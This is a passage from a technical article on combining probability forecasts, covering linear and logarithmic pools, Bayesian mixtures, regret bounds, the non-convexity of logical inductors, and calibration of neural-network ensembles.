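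Under the logarithmic score, a family of pools meets that weaker goal. The power mean of order r raises each probability to the power r, averages the results, takes the r-th root and rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. Order 1 gives the linear pool, and the limit at order 0 gives the logarithmic pool. *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation* (Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proves that the pool of every order from 0 to 1 does at least as well as the members' average score in every case. A power mean of order 0 or more is never below the geometric mean, and for orders up to 1 the means sum to at most 1 before rescaling, so rescaling can't lower them.

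Both arguments are necessary. Taking the highest probability for each world, which is the limit of large r, can lower a probability the forecasters agree on. If two forecasters report (0.9, 0.03, 0.07) and (0.9, 0.07, 0.03), the highest values sum to 1.04, and rescaling lowers the first world from 0.9 to 0.865. Taking the lowest probability for each world can lower a probability too much when the forecasters disagree. With reports of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.01, 0.99), the first world gets 0.091 after rescaling. If that world turns out to be the actual one, the pool's logarithmic score is 2.40, worse than the members' average of 2.36.

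The guarantee doesn't determine which order is best. In tests on groups of ten neural networks, Razafindralambo and colleagues found the best logarithmic scores at orders of 0.3 to 0.5 for images of skin lesions, 0.6 to 1 for film reviews, and 1.2 to 1.6, which is outside the guaranteed range, for photographs of 100 kinds of object.

### Averaging predictions or mixing whole records

Over a long series of predictions, an aggregator would like to score nearly as well as the best forecaster, not just the average one. A linear pool with fixed weights doesn't guarantee this. Suppose one forecaster always assigns probability 0.99 to the true outcome and another always assigns it 0.5. Their equal-weight average assigns it 0.745. Over 100 predictions, the first forecaster's logarithmic scores, where lower is better, add up to 1.0 and the average's add up to 29.4. The difference is about 28 nats,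 the unit for logarithmic scores with natural logarithms, and it grows without limit as the series continues.

A Bayesian mixture averages the probabilities that the forecasters give to the whole record of outcomes instead. If forecaster i has initial weight wᵢ and gives the record probability Pᵢ(record), then

P(record) = w₁P₁(record) + … + wₙPₙ(record) ≥ wᵢPᵢ(record).

A forecaster's total logarithmic score is −ln of the probability she gave the whole record, so taking −ln of both sides shows that the mixture's total is at most ln(1/wᵢ) above forecaster i's. This limit is the same however long the record is. It is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, for two equally weighted forecasters, and about 4.6 nats for 100.

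To predict one outcome at a time, the mixture uses the moving weights from the section on updating, multiplying each forecaster's weight by the probability she gave the last outcome. In the example, the second forecaster's weight falls to about 0.1% after ten predictions. A fixed linear pool gives the outcome at least wᵢ times forecaster i's probability, so it can fall behind her by up to ln(1/wᵢ) on every prediction, while the mixture can fall behind her by at most that amount over all predictions combined.

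*Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) shows that some betting markets work as Bayesian mixtures. A Kelly bettor chooses her stake to maximize the expected logarithm of her wealth. If every trader does this and takes the price as given, the market price is the wealth-weighted average of their probabilities. When an event happens, each trader's wealth is multiplied by her probability divided by the price, which is Bayes' rule. The accuracy guarantee then follows because no trader's wealth can exceed the total in the market. In a simulation of 100 traders with fixed opinions, the price still closely tracked the observed frequency of the event.

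Similar guarantees exist for squared error. Korotin, V'yugin and Burnaev (2025), in *Online Algorithm for Aggregating Experts' Predictions with Unbounded Quadratic Loss*, note that if the losses have a known upper limit, existing algorithms keep the aggregator's total loss at most a constant above the best expert's. These algorithms shrink each expert's weight exponentially as her losses accumulate. Korotin and colleagues adjust the rate of shrinkage as larger losses appear, so the limit doesn't have to be known beforehand.

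### Learning the weights

The mixture can keep up with its best member and still do much worse than another combination. Suppose forecaster 1 gives the true outcome probability 0.9 on odd days and 0.1 on even days, and forecaster 2 does the reverse. Over 100 days, each has a total logarithmic score of 120.4 (lower is better), and so does their mixture. After every odd day, the mixture shifts weight to forecaster 1, who gives the next day's true outcome only 0.1. The fixed average gives the true outcome 0.5 every day and totals 69.3.

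Waxman, Llorente and Djurić (2025) explain in *Bayesian Ensembling* that the weights in a Bayesian mixture concentrate on the best model even when no model is right, and that the mixture can do arbitrarily worse than the best fixed average. They propose learning the weights of a linear pool directly from its logarithmic score, and show that this is the same problem as choosing an investment portfolio. Each forecaster corresponds to a stock, and the probability the forecaster gave the outcome is the factor by which the stock's price changes. A linear pool with fixed weights corresponds to a portfolio that an investor rebalances to the same proportions every day, while a Bayesian mixture corresponds to one that the investor buys and then leaves alone.

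This lets forecasters use algorithms from portfolio theory. The learned weights clearly outperformed a Bayesian mixture in all the experiments by Waxman and colleagues, which included neural networks and models of market volatility. The mixture is still the better choice if one of the models generated the data.

Work on learning weights measures success by regret, the learner's total loss minus that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. If regret grows more slowly than the number of predictions T, the average regret per prediction shrinks toward zero. For bounded scores, Neyman and Roughgarden prove that a simple algorithm for learning the matched pool's weights has regret of at most a constant times √T. After each outcome, the algorithm moves the weights a little in the direction that would have improved the last score. Its regret is measured against the best fixed weights, which are harder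 to match than the best single expert.

When conditions change, the best expert over the whole period may be a poor standard. *Adaptive Bayesian Online Learning via Expert Aggregation* (2026) bounds regret on any interval of time, meaning the pool's total loss minus that of the best expert on that interval. With bounded losses and suitable settings, regret grows only slightly faster than the square root of the interval's length.

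Accuracy is harder to guarantee for the logarithmic pool, because one member's near-zero probability can cause a very large loss. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2022) shows that no algorithm can guarantee vanishing regret if an adversary controls both the forecasts and the outcomes. Suppose the algorithm starts by giving expert 1 at least half the weight. The adversary makes expert 1 give the first outcome a probability of e⁻ᵀ while expert 2 gives it 0.5, and then makes that outcome happen. The logarithmic pool loses at least about T/2 nats. Expert 2 forecasts perfectly from then on, so the algorithm never recovers the loss. A linear pool with equal weights would have lost only about 1.4 nats on the first forecast.

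The adversary loses this power if the experts must be calibrated. On a yes-or-no question, a calibrated expert gives the true answer a probability of 0.001 or less at most once in a thousand cases, and still smaller probabilities correspondingly less often. Because disastrous predictions are this rare, Neyman and Roughgarden can prove that their algorithm's expected regret, compared with the best fixed weights, grows no faster than √T·log T. The adversary can still choose how the experts' forecasts depend on one another. Assuming that the experts are calibrated is therefore useful even though the pool itself may not be calibrated.

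The bound still holds when the experts are imperfectly calibrated, as long as no expert understates the probability of any outcome by more than a constant factor. For example, events to which an expert gives 1% may happen 5% of the time, provided the ratio of actual frequency to forecast doesn't keep growing as her forecasts approach zero.

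## Averages of logical inductors

The forecasters so far have been uncertain about things like tomorrow's weather, which nobody can settle by thinking. People can also be uncertain about mathematical questions, which thinking can settle. For example, the definition of π determines whether its 87,653rd digit is a 7, so anyone with enough time could work it out. Someone who hasn't done so might reasonably give it a probability of 10%, but *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) explains that the probability axioms don't allow this. A coherent forecaster gives a statement at least as much probability as anything that implies it. If the digit is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" logically implies that it is, so she must be as sure of the digit as she is that 1 + 1 = 2.

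Requiring resistance to betting opponents is too strict in the same way. A bettor who has computed the digit is certain to win money from anyone who prices it at 10%, so only someone who knew every logical truth would be safe. Garrabrant and colleagues propose a weaker standard that a computer program can meet. It limits how long the bettors can compute and rules out only unlimited profits. A reasoner that meets this standard is called a logical inductor.

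### The logical induction criterion

The definition begins with a deductive process, a program that outputs theorems over time. Formally, it is a computable sequence D₁ ⊆ D₂ ⊆ … of finite sets of sentences. For example, Dₙ could contain every theorem with a proof of at most n characters in Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers.

A market is a program that gives every sentence φ a price Pₙ(φ) on each day n. Prices are rational numbers from 0 to 1, and we can read them as probabilities. A share of φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise.

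A trader is a program that writes an order for each day n in time polynomial in n. The order is a formula that can refer to that day's prices and all earlier ones, such as "buy a number of shares of φ equal to the price of ψ minus the price of φ". The number of shares must vary continuously with the prices, so a trader can't switch abruptly from buying to selling when a price crosses 50 cents.

We also need a way to value shares whose truth is still unknown. On day n, call an assignment of true and false to all sentences plausible if it makes every sentence in Dₙ true and obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not". Each plausible assignment W gives a value to everything the trader has bought and sold so far, including the cash it has spent or received. If Tᵢ is the trade on day i, these values form the set

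{ W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) : n ≥ 1 and W is plausible on day n }.

The trader exploits the market if this set has a lower limit but no upper limit. A market is a logical inductor over a deductive process if no polynomial-time trader exploits it. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes this roughly as meaning that no such trader with finite risk tolerance can make unbounded profits.

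Suppose a market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. Until the theorem appears in the deductive process, the trader may seem to be losing money, but it has spent only a limited amount. After that, it gains 50 cents a day, so it exploits the market.

A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose PA proves "φ or ψ" but proves neither φ nor ψ. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in total. Once "φ or ψ" has been proved, those shares are worth at least $10 in every plausible assignment.

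Garrabrant and colleagues prove that every deductive process has a computable logical inductor. Their algorithm works through a list of all polynomial-time traders, adding one each day. It gives the traders budgets, scales down those later in the list, and adds up their orders. On day n, it searches for prices at which the combined order gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars under any assignment of truth values. Such prices exist by Brouwer's fixed point theorem, because the orders vary continuously with prices. The total gain from the combined orders therefore stays below $1, so no trader on the list can exploit the market.

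The algorithm is far too slow to use. Garrabrant and colleagues also show that no computable function gives the time an inductor will take to come close to certainty about a given theorem.

### What follows from the criterion

The price of each sentence converges, because a trader could otherwise buy at the low points and sell at the high points forever. The limiting prices are coherent, so theorems get probability 1 and the addition rule holds. Sentences that PA can neither prove nor refute get probabilities strictly between 0 and 1.

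A logical inductor learns to assign high probability to theorems before they are proved. If a fast program writes out a sequence of theorems φ₁, φ₂, …, the probability the inductor assigns to φₙ on day n approaches 1 as n grows, even if the deductive process won't reach the proof until much later. If no efficient test can distinguish the pattern of true and false sentences in a sequence from random, the inductor's probabilities approach the fraction of sentences that are true. It therefore comes to assign about 10% to "this digit is a 7" for distant digits of π that it has no fast way to predict.

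A version of calibration also holds. Suppose infinitely many sentences in such a sequence have prices near 80% on their own days. If the fraction of these that are true converges, it converges to about 80%. The fraction might never converge, for example if the sentences come in ever larger blocks that are all true or all false, but it still keeps returning to about 80%.

Logical inductors also have sensible opinions about themselves. For each n, a standard construction from logic gives a sentence that refers to its own price:

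φₙ: "Pₙ(φₙ) < 1/2".

The sentence is true exactly when its price on day n is below 50 cents. If the price were often well below 50 cents, traders could buy shares and collect $1 on each. If it were often well above, they could sell shares that turn out to be worthless. The price therefore converges to 50 cents, so closely that no polynomial-time trader can tell which side it is on. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to a friend with a precise brain scanner who asks how confident you are that your confidence in this very claim will be below 80% at 10 a.m. tomorrow. Your confidence has to stay so close to 80% that you can't tell whether the scanner will show it above or below.

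### The counterexample

Sam Eisenstat asked whether every rational average of two logical inductors over the same deductive process is a logical inductor. The weights have to be rational because prices do. In *The set of Logical Inductors is not Convex*, Scott Garrabrant used the self-referential sentences above to prove that some of these averages are not logical inductors.

Let P be any logical inductor over PA, and let φₙ be the sentence "Pₙ(φₙ) < 1/2". As we have seen,

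Pₙ(φₙ) → 1/2.

Let f(n) be the time needed to compute Pₙ(φₙ). Anyone with that much time can compute the price, compare it with 1/2 and learn whether φₙ is true. No polynomial-time trader can learn this in time to trade on day n. If one could, it could exploit P by buying the true sentences and selling the false ones at about 50 cents each.

The second inductor, P′, comes from the same algorithm with a longer list of traders. It includes every trader that runs in time polynomial in f(n), and therefore every trader that runs in time polynomial in n. Since none of them exploits P′, it is also a logical inductor. But some of the traders on the longer list can compute whether φₙ is true on day n, and they would exploit P′ if its price didn't approach the truth. Let t(φₙ) be 1 if φₙ is true and 0 if it is false. Then

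P′ₙ(φₙ) − t(φₙ) → 0.

There is no paradox here for P′, because φₙ refers only to the prices of P.

The equal-weight average P″ = (P + P′)/2 therefore satisfies

P″ₙ(φₙ) − (1 + 2t(φₙ))/4 → 0.

| | If φₙ is true | If φₙ is false |
|---|---|---|
| Price under P | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |
| Price under P′ | about 1 | about 0 |
| Price under the average | about 0.75 | about 0.25 |
| Profitable trade | buy for 0.75, collect 1 | sell for 0.25, pay nothing |

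A simple trader can exploit these prices. It buys a share of φₙ when the price is near 3/4, sells one when the price is near 1/4, waits until the deductive process settles φₙ, then starts again with a later sentence. It earns about 25 cents each round. Because it bets on only one sentence at a time, it never risks much more than 75 cents, while its profits grow without limit. The average is therefore not a logical inductor.

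This trader obeys the rules for traders. Its order for 4 × (price − 1/2) shares varies continuously with the price, buying one share at 3/4 and selling one at 1/4. The trader can check whether a sentence has been settled by searching the published theorems a little further each day. The search may take a very long time, but the definition of exploitation sets no limit on how long profits take to arrive.

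The trader also profits under other weights. If P, the weaker inductor, has weight w, the price approaches 1 − w/2 for true sentences and w/2 for false ones, so the trader earns about w/2 per share. Even a weight of 1% leaves a steady profit of about half a cent per share.

### Why the average is exploitable

Traders in the first market cannot learn whether φₙ is true before they trade, but traders in the averaged market can infer it from the price. The second inductor's price contains the result of a long computation. Averaging halves that price's influence, but the average is still above 1/2 if φₙ is true and below 1/2 if it is false. The rules allow a trader's order to depend on the day's prices without the trader having to compute them, so a polynomial-time trader can use an answer it could not have computed in time. It can then trade at a price that only partly reflects that answer.

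This resembles the underconfidence that comes from averaging calibrated forecasters, although the comparison is an interpretation and the proof doesn't rely on it. In the earlier two-signal example, events with an average forecast of 0.8 happened 94.1% of the time. Here, the sentences priced at 0.75 are all true once n is large. In both cases, anyone who knows how the average was made can improve it by moving it further from 1/2. The two inductors' prices always differ by about 1/2, so the formula for the linear pool's underconfidence gives 1/4 × (1/2)² = 0.0625, which matches the direct calculation if half of the sentences are true.

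This case differs from the two-signal example, where both forecasters knew something useful and the best forecast needed both reports. Here the first inductor adds nothing about φₙ, and the best price is the second inductor's. The failure is also more serious than a poor record, because a bettor with limited computing time can make unlimited profit from it.

Averaging still improves accuracy in the usual sense. On these sentences, the Brier scores approach 0.25 for P and 0 for P′. The average's score approaches 0.0625, which is better than the mean of their scores, 0.125.

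### What the average keeps

The average of two logical inductors loses the logical induction property but keeps several of its consequences. Its prices converge because both inductors' prices do, and its limiting prices are coherent because averages of coherent forecasts are coherent. If a fast program writes out a sequence of theorems, both inductors' prices for them approach 1, so the average's prices do too. A sentence that PA can neither prove nor refute still gets a limiting probability strictly between 0 and 1.

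The average loses calibration, since the sentences it prices near 3/4 are all true from some day on. It also loses accurate knowledge of its own prices. Let ψₙ be the statement that the average's price for φₙ on day n is above 0.6. For large n, ψₙ is true exactly when φₙ is true, and PA can prove each of these equivalences by running the computations. Both inductors therefore come to give ψₙ nearly the same price as φₙ, so the average gives ψₙ only about 3/4 when it is true. A logical inductor's prices for such true statements about its own current prices would approach 1.

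Averaging log-odds one sentence at a time would defeat this trader. The second inductor's odds on φₙ approach zero or infinity while the first's stay near 1, so the pooled price approaches φₙ's truth value. But the method can fail on other sentences, because pooling each one separately loses coherence, as it did on forecasting websites. If exactly one of three sentences is true and PA can't settle which, the pooled prices can converge to a total below $1. A trader can then profit by buying one share of each every day, since the three shares together are certain to be worth $1.

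A Bayesian mixture shifts weight toward whichever forecaster predicted better, so it would at least come to favor the second inductor as the φₙ are settled.

### Inductors that can see each other

One person who replied to *The set of Logical Inductors is not Convex* noted that the two inductors have very different strengths, and asked whether averaging would be safe if the traders in each market could also see the other market's prices, or if such traders at least couldn't exploit either market. This condition excludes the counterexample, because a trader in the first market who saw the second market's price for φₙ would know whether to buy or sell at 50 cents, and would exploit P.

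The replies don't answer the question, and no later answer is known. The average must be a logical inductor under a stronger condition, namely that no polynomial-time trader can exploit the two markets even by trading in both at once. This is because buying a share at the average price costs the same as buying half a share in each market, so any trader who could exploit the average could also exploit the pair.

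But under the stronger condition, the two markets' prices converge on any sequence of sentences that a fast program can write out, so averaging them eventually changes little. If the markets priced a sentence differently, a trader could buy it in the cheaper market and sell it in the more expensive one without risk. If it traded a number of shares equal to the price difference each day, it would earn the square of that difference. The condition requires its total earnings to be finite, so the differences must shrink to zero. The original question is harder because traders who can see both markets but trade in only one can't make this riskless trade.

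### Averages of limiting beliefs

Sam Eisenstat asked, in a comment on *The set of Logical Inductors is not Convex*, whether the set of limits of logical inductors is convex. A limit here is the set of probabilities that an inductor's prices converge to. The counterexample doesn't answer this, because it depends on the prices of φₙ on day n. The deductive process eventually settles each φₙ, and both inductors' prices for it converge to its truth value, so the two limits and any average of them agree about every φₙ.

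A reply to Eisenstat, which credits a conversation with Garrabrant and Michael Dennis, shows by counting that the set of limits of logical inductors isn't convex. Every logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices, and there are only countably many computer programs, so there are only countably many limits. But two different limits have uncountably many weighted averages, one for each weight between 0 and 1, so most of these averages can't be the limit of any logical inductor.

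This argument doesn't settle the question for any particular average, such as the one with weights of one half. The reply suggests that the interesting question is about rational or computable weights, which counting can't rule out because there are only countably many of them. No answer has been found to this question or to the one about inductors that see each other.

Eisenstat also mentioned a version of the question that he considered less natural. It uses Pₙ(φₙ), the price an inductor gives the nth sentence of a sequence on day n. The inductor's record consists of the lower limit of this price as n grows, for every sequence that a fast program can write out. The counting argument applies here too, because each inductor produces only one such record.

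### Restricting the traders

Another reply describes a setting in which averaging is safe. If we allow only what its writer calls convex traders, and fix each trader's weight in advance, there is a natural convex set of forecasters that do well against all of them. For each history, these forecasters are the minima of a convex function on the probability distributions over infinite sequences of observations. The minima of a convex function form a convex set because, if two points both have the lowest value, the function can't be higher anywhere between them.

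A single share gives some intuition for this. Suppose the traders' combined demand for the share never rises as its price goes up. Then the prices at which they want neither to buy nor to sell form an interval, so the average of two such prices is another one. The trader in the counterexample does the opposite, buying at 75 cents and selling at 25. It treats a high price as evidence that the share is worth even more, which makes sense only if the price contains information that the price doesn't fully reflect.

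## Calibration in ensembles of neural networks

A deep ensemble is a linear pool whose members are neural networks. Researchers usually train several networks of the same design on the same data, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the training examples, and then take the simple average of the networks' output probabilities. Measurements since 2020 show that this averaging can improve or worsen calibration, depending mainly on how overconfident the networks are to begin with. Researchers had long believed that it improves calibration, although the theorem on averages of calibrated forecasts implies that it worsens calibration when calibrated networks disagree.

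### Expected calibration error and temperature scaling

A classifier assigns a probability to each of several classes, such as the kinds of object a photograph might show. Most studies of neural networks check calibration only for the class with the highest probability. That probability is the network's confidence, and the network is calibrated in this narrower sense if it is right on 80% of the images where its confidence is 80%.

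Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures the departure from this ideal. It sorts the cases into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its share of the cases:

ECE = Σ (share of cases in bin) · |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|.

Suppose a network has an average confidence of 0.95 on 600 images and gets 90% of them right. On another 400, its average confidence is 0.6 and it gets half right. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.07. ECE uses the absolute value of each gap, so an underconfident network with gaps of the same size would have the same ECE.

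Temperature scaling, the standard correction, raises each class's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. The forecast becomes less confident when the temperature T is above 1 and more confident when it is below 1. On a yes-or-no question this is the extremizing formula with a = 1/T, so T = 0.5 turns the two-signal example's average of 0.8 into the correct 0.941. Researchers usually choose the temperature that gives the best logarithmic score on data held out from training. Scaling a single forecast never changes which class is most probable, so it doesn't affect accuracy.

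### Why ensembling looked like a cure

According to *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (McAfee and Barnes, 2025), the consensus in the literature is that ensembling improves ECE. The paper cites a 2019 comparison by Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues. The networks in such comparisons were typically overconfident. Once a large network has memorized its training examples, training can still lower the loss by magnifying the network's weights, which pushes its probabilities toward 0 and 1. Averaging the predictions of networks that disagree moves the probabilities back from these extremes.

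*On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (Fredsgaard and Schmidt, 2025) shows the size of this effect on several tasks, including sorting news articles into four topics. Without weight decay, a penalty that discourages large weights, single networks had an average ECE of 10.3% on the news task. Their logarithmic score was 1.085 with an error rate of only 12%, so they must often have assigned nearly all the probability to a wrong topic. An ensemble of eight had an ECE of 2.9%. With weight decay, the single networks were better calibrated, at 4.5%, and the ensemble had an ECE of 2.0%, a smaller improvement.

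Rahaman and Thiery (2020) argued in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles* that researchers had credited ensembles with improving calibration in general, when they only correct overconfidence. They trained 30 networks on each of three image collections, using only 1,000 to 5,000 training images. For each network they drew a version of the reliability curve that plots accuracy minus confidence against confidence. The curve is flat at zero for a calibrated network, below zero for an overconfident one and above zero for an underconfident one. On all three collections, averaging the 30 forecasts moved the curve upward. This improves calibration when the individual networks are overconfident, but worsens it when they are already calibrated or underconfident.

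Some popular training methods tend to make networks underconfident. One of them, mixup, blends pairs of training images and their labels, so a network might be trained on an image that is 70% cat and 30% dog. Rahaman and Thiery found that networks trained this way tend to be underconfident, and that ensembling them makes the problem worse. They found the same with substitutes for an ensemble that require less computation. With mixup on CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small photographs in 100 classes, they averaged twenty forecasts made by randomly switching off parts of a network. The average had an ECE of 9.1%, compared with 4.9% for the single forecasts.

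### A ceiling on the ensemble's confidence

Wu and Gales (2021), in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?*, explain the loss of confidence with a short inequality. Suppose one network gives cat, dog and fox probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. The ensemble gives 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, so its confidence is 0.5, although the networks' own confidences average 0.65. In general, let y be the ensemble's top class. No network gives y more probability than it gives its own top class, and therefore

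(p₁(y) + … + pₙ(y)) / n ≤ (max p₁ + … + max pₙ) / n.

The left side is the ensemble's confidence, and the right side is the members' average confidence. They are equal only when y is a top choice of every network.

Suppose that each network's average confidence equals its accuracy. The ensemble's average confidence then can't exceed the networks' average accuracy. If the ensemble is more accurate than its average member, which is the usual reason for building one, it must be underconfident by at least the gain in accuracy, and its ECE must be at least as large as that gain.

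Suppose three calibrated networks answer yes-or-no questions with confidence 0.8 and err independently. When all three agree, their average gives the shared answer 0.8, but that answer is right 98.5% of the time. When they split two to one, the average gives the majority answer 0.6, but that answer is right 80% of the time. The ensemble is underconfident in both cases, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is the gap between its accuracy of 89.6% and its average confidence of 70.4%, or about 19 percentage points. Real networks trained on the same data make many of the same mistakes, so both the gain in accuracy and the damage to calibration are usually much smaller.

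Averaging preserves one weak form of calibration. Wu and Gales show that if each network's average probability for every class matches that class's frequency, the ensemble's does too. This form is weak because a network could satisfy it by assigning every image the same probabilities, equal to the class frequencies.

They tested the argument on CIFAR-100, with 45,000 images for training, 5,000 for choosing temperatures and 10,000 for testing. After they calibrated the individual networks, the ensembles were still underconfident for all the designs they plotted. The best temperature for an ensemble was also consistently lower than the best for its members.

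Another of their tests comes closer to the theorem's setting of calibrated but different forecasters. They calibrated ensembles of four different designs, which had ECEs between 1.56% and 2.19%, and combined them with weights fitted to the data. The combination was more accurate than any of the four, at 83.75%, but its ECE was worse than any of theirs, at 2.24%. Calibrating the combination lowered its ECE to 1.20%.

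### The El Niño study

McAfee and Barnes knew of these results but still call it surprising that their own ensembles had worse calibration than their members. They were forecasting El Niño, the irregular warming of the tropical Pacific, using data from climate simulations covering 1850 to 2100. Each network used three months of sea temperatures, ocean heat and winds to predict the state of the Pacific in each of the next 24 months. The four possible states were equally common and ranged from La Niña (the cold phase) to El Niño.

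They trained three ensembles of 100 networks each, on simulated data ending in 1949, 2024 and 2098 respectively, and tested all three on the years 1850 to 1949 in simulations that the networks had not seen. Averaged over the 24 months, each ensemble scored better than all of its members. The members were well calibrated. The ensembles were reasonably well calibrated too, but had a higher ECE than almost all of their members because they were underconfident, mostly in forecasts a few months ahead.

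At those short ranges, an ensemble could be more accurate than its best member but have worse Brier and logarithmic scores. This is consistent with the convex-loss guarantee, which ensures only that the pool scores no worse than its members do on average. McAfee and Barnes attribute part of the deficit to training each network on all 24 months at once. When they trained separate ensembles of ten networks for single lead times, the ensembles beat all their members on these scores too, but remained underconfident.

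Temperature scaling after averaging corrected the ensembles' underconfidence. McAfee and Barnes chose a separate temperature for each lead time because the underconfidence depended strongly on lead time. The scaling brought the ensembles' expected calibration error within the range of their members' and removed their deficit in the other scores at short lead times.

### Calibrating the members or the ensemble

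One can apply temperature scaling to each network separately before averaging their forecasts, or fit a single temperature to the averaged forecast. Rahaman and Thiery recommend the second method, which they call "pool-then-calibrate", and report that it can halve an ensemble's ECE when the training set is small.

Fredsgaard and Schmidt compared using a separate temperature for each network with using a single temperature for all of them. They applied the shared temperature before averaging but chose it to optimize the averaged forecast's logarithmic score. In a one-run check, this gave nearly the same results as scaling after averaging. The table shows the ensembles' ECE in their study and in Wu and Gales's. Fredsgaard and Schmidt's figures are from the runs that held out 5% of the training data.

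| Study and task | No scaling | Each network scaled | Scaled for the ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Gales, LeNet | 11.55% | 3.24% | 2.19% |
| Wu and Gales, DenseNet-100 | 2.54% | 2.08% | 1.83% |
| Wu and Gales, DenseNet-121 | 1.58% | 1.62% | 1.56% |
| Wu and Gales, Wide ResNet | 3.22% | 1.88% | 1.82% |
| Fredsgaard and Schmidt, photographs | 0.9% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Fredsgaard and Schmidt, chemical compounds | 2.8% | 4.8% | 3.9% |
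| Fredsgaard and Schmidt, forest types | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Fredsgaard and Schmidt, news topics | 2.1% | 4.2% | 2.1% |

Scaling for the ensemble is never worse than scaling each network, but is often only slightly better. In Wu and Gales's study, the advantage clearly exceeds the margin of error only for LeNet, an old and much less accurate design.

Calibrating each network made three of the last four ensembles worse, and on the news task it doubled the ECE. This is probably because the networks' overconfidence and the effect of averaging had been partly canceling each other out, and calibrating the networks removed only the overconfidence.

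Fredsgaard and Schmidt also used this cancellation to improve ensembles. Training usually stops when a network's score on held-out data no longer improves. When they based stopping on the ensemble's score instead, the individual networks trained for longer and were generally worse calibrated. The ensembles became more accurate, and their calibration improved on three tasks and held steady on the fourth. Temperature scaling afterward gave no significant further benefit.

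Calibrating the members before averaging them still makes sense when some are much more overconfident than others. Suppose one network outputs a 0.99 probability of "cat" over "dog" when its evidence supports only 0.6, and a calibrated network outputs 0.1. Their average is 0.545, which favors "cat" only because the first network is overconfident. With its output corrected to 0.6, the average is 0.35.

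In *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift*, Kumar, Ma and colleagues (2022) used this approach to combine a standard model with one designed to cope with unfamiliar data. They chose each model's temperature so that its average confidence matched its accuracy on familiar data, then averaged the two models' probabilities. Over 11 datasets, the combination was right 90.3% of the time on familiar data and 74.5% on unfamiliar data, compared with 88.7% and 72.3% for the better single model. These figures measure accuracy, so they don't show that the combined probabilities were calibrated. Wu and Gales calibrated both before and after combining, using four designs.

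Each network can be given its own temperature before averaging, even if every network held out a different part of the data. Choosing a temperature for the ensemble after averaging requires examples that none of the networks trained on, which leaves less data for training. However, scaling after averaging needs only the averaged probabilities and never changes the ensemble's top class, while scaling beforehand needs every network's output and can occasionally change the top class.

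### Adjusting disagreement separately

A single temperature makes all of an ensemble's forecasts more confident or all of them less so, which poorly suits an ensemble that is underconfident on familiar cases and overconfident on unfamiliar ones. *JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht et al., 2026) proposes a method that uses two constants to adjust two kinds of uncertainty. It compares them to a group of doctors who all say a case is too unclear to diagnose and a group who give confident but contradictory diagnoses.

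The method works on the scores that a network converts into probabilities, which are the logarithms of those probabilities up to a constant. Let fᵢ be network i's scores for a case and f the average over all the networks. JUCAL replaces fᵢ with

(f + c₂ · (fᵢ − f)) / c₁,

converts the new scores into probabilities and averages them. The constant c₁ is an ordinary temperature, and c₂ stretches or shrinks the networks' disagreement. With c₂ = 1 the method is a linear pool of networks that share a temperature. With c₂ = 0 the disagreement disappears, which leaves the equal-weight logarithmic pool at temperature c₁.

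Two pairs of networks show what the second constant adds. Both pairs average 0.8 on a yes-or-no question, but only one pair agrees.

| | Reports of 0.8 and 0.8 | Reports of 0.99 and 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Average, then temperature 0.5 | 0.941 | 0.941 |
| JUCAL with c₁ = 0.5 and c₂ = 2 | 0.941 | 0.519 |

Heiss and colleagues choose the two constants that give the best logarithmic score on held-out data. They tested JUCAL on six text classification tasks, each with the full training data and with a tenth of it, using ensembles of 5 or 50 fine-tuned language models. For ensembles of 50, JUCAL had a better logarithmic score than scaling after averaging in all 12 cases. It improved that score by up to 15% and shortened the list of classes needed to include the right one, typically 99% of the time, by up to 20%. In most cases, five models with JUCAL did better than 50 with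 ordinary temperature scaling.

This makes JUCAL the strongest of these methods when the networks' disagreement is informative but too large or too small. It needs every network's output and enough held-out data to fit two constants. Heiss and colleagues note that their tests used rather large held-out sets.

### What to measure

A practitioner should test the ensemble's calibration directly, because an ensemble can be miscalibrated even when its members are well calibrated, and poor calibration in the members may be harmless. A reliability curve is more useful than ECE alone because it also shows the direction of the error. If the ensemble is underconfident, adding networks won't help, but a temperature below 1 may.

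Anyone who measures expected calibration error (ECE) should also check a proper score, such as the logarithmic score, since ECE can improve while the forecast gets worse. When Wu and Gales chose temperatures to minimize ECE, scaling the DenseNet-100 ensemble lowered its ECE from 2.54% to 1.83% but worsened its logarithmic score from 0.670 to 0.685.

The held-out set must be large enough to choose the temperature reliably. On the chemical compounds, Fredsgaard and Schmidt found that holding out 1% of the training data, about 33 compounds, and fitting a shared temperature raised the ensemble's ECE from 3.4% to 8.4%. Holding out too much can also raise the error rate, which rose from 4.1% to 4.7% on the photographs when they held out 20% instead of 1%. They got the best results in most settings by holding out 1% to 5%.

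Calibration can also look good overall because errors in different groups of cases cancel. Rahaman and Thiery found that networks grew more overconfident on images further from their training data. McAfee and Barnes saw a similar pattern when they applied their networks to the simulated climate of the later 21st century. Forecasts more than about ten months ahead got worse but slightly more confident. The networks also disagreed more, so averaging helped more than before. A temperature below 1, chosen on data from the old climate, would reduce that benefit, so practitioners should check calibration again when conditions change.

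## Pooling the forecasts of language models

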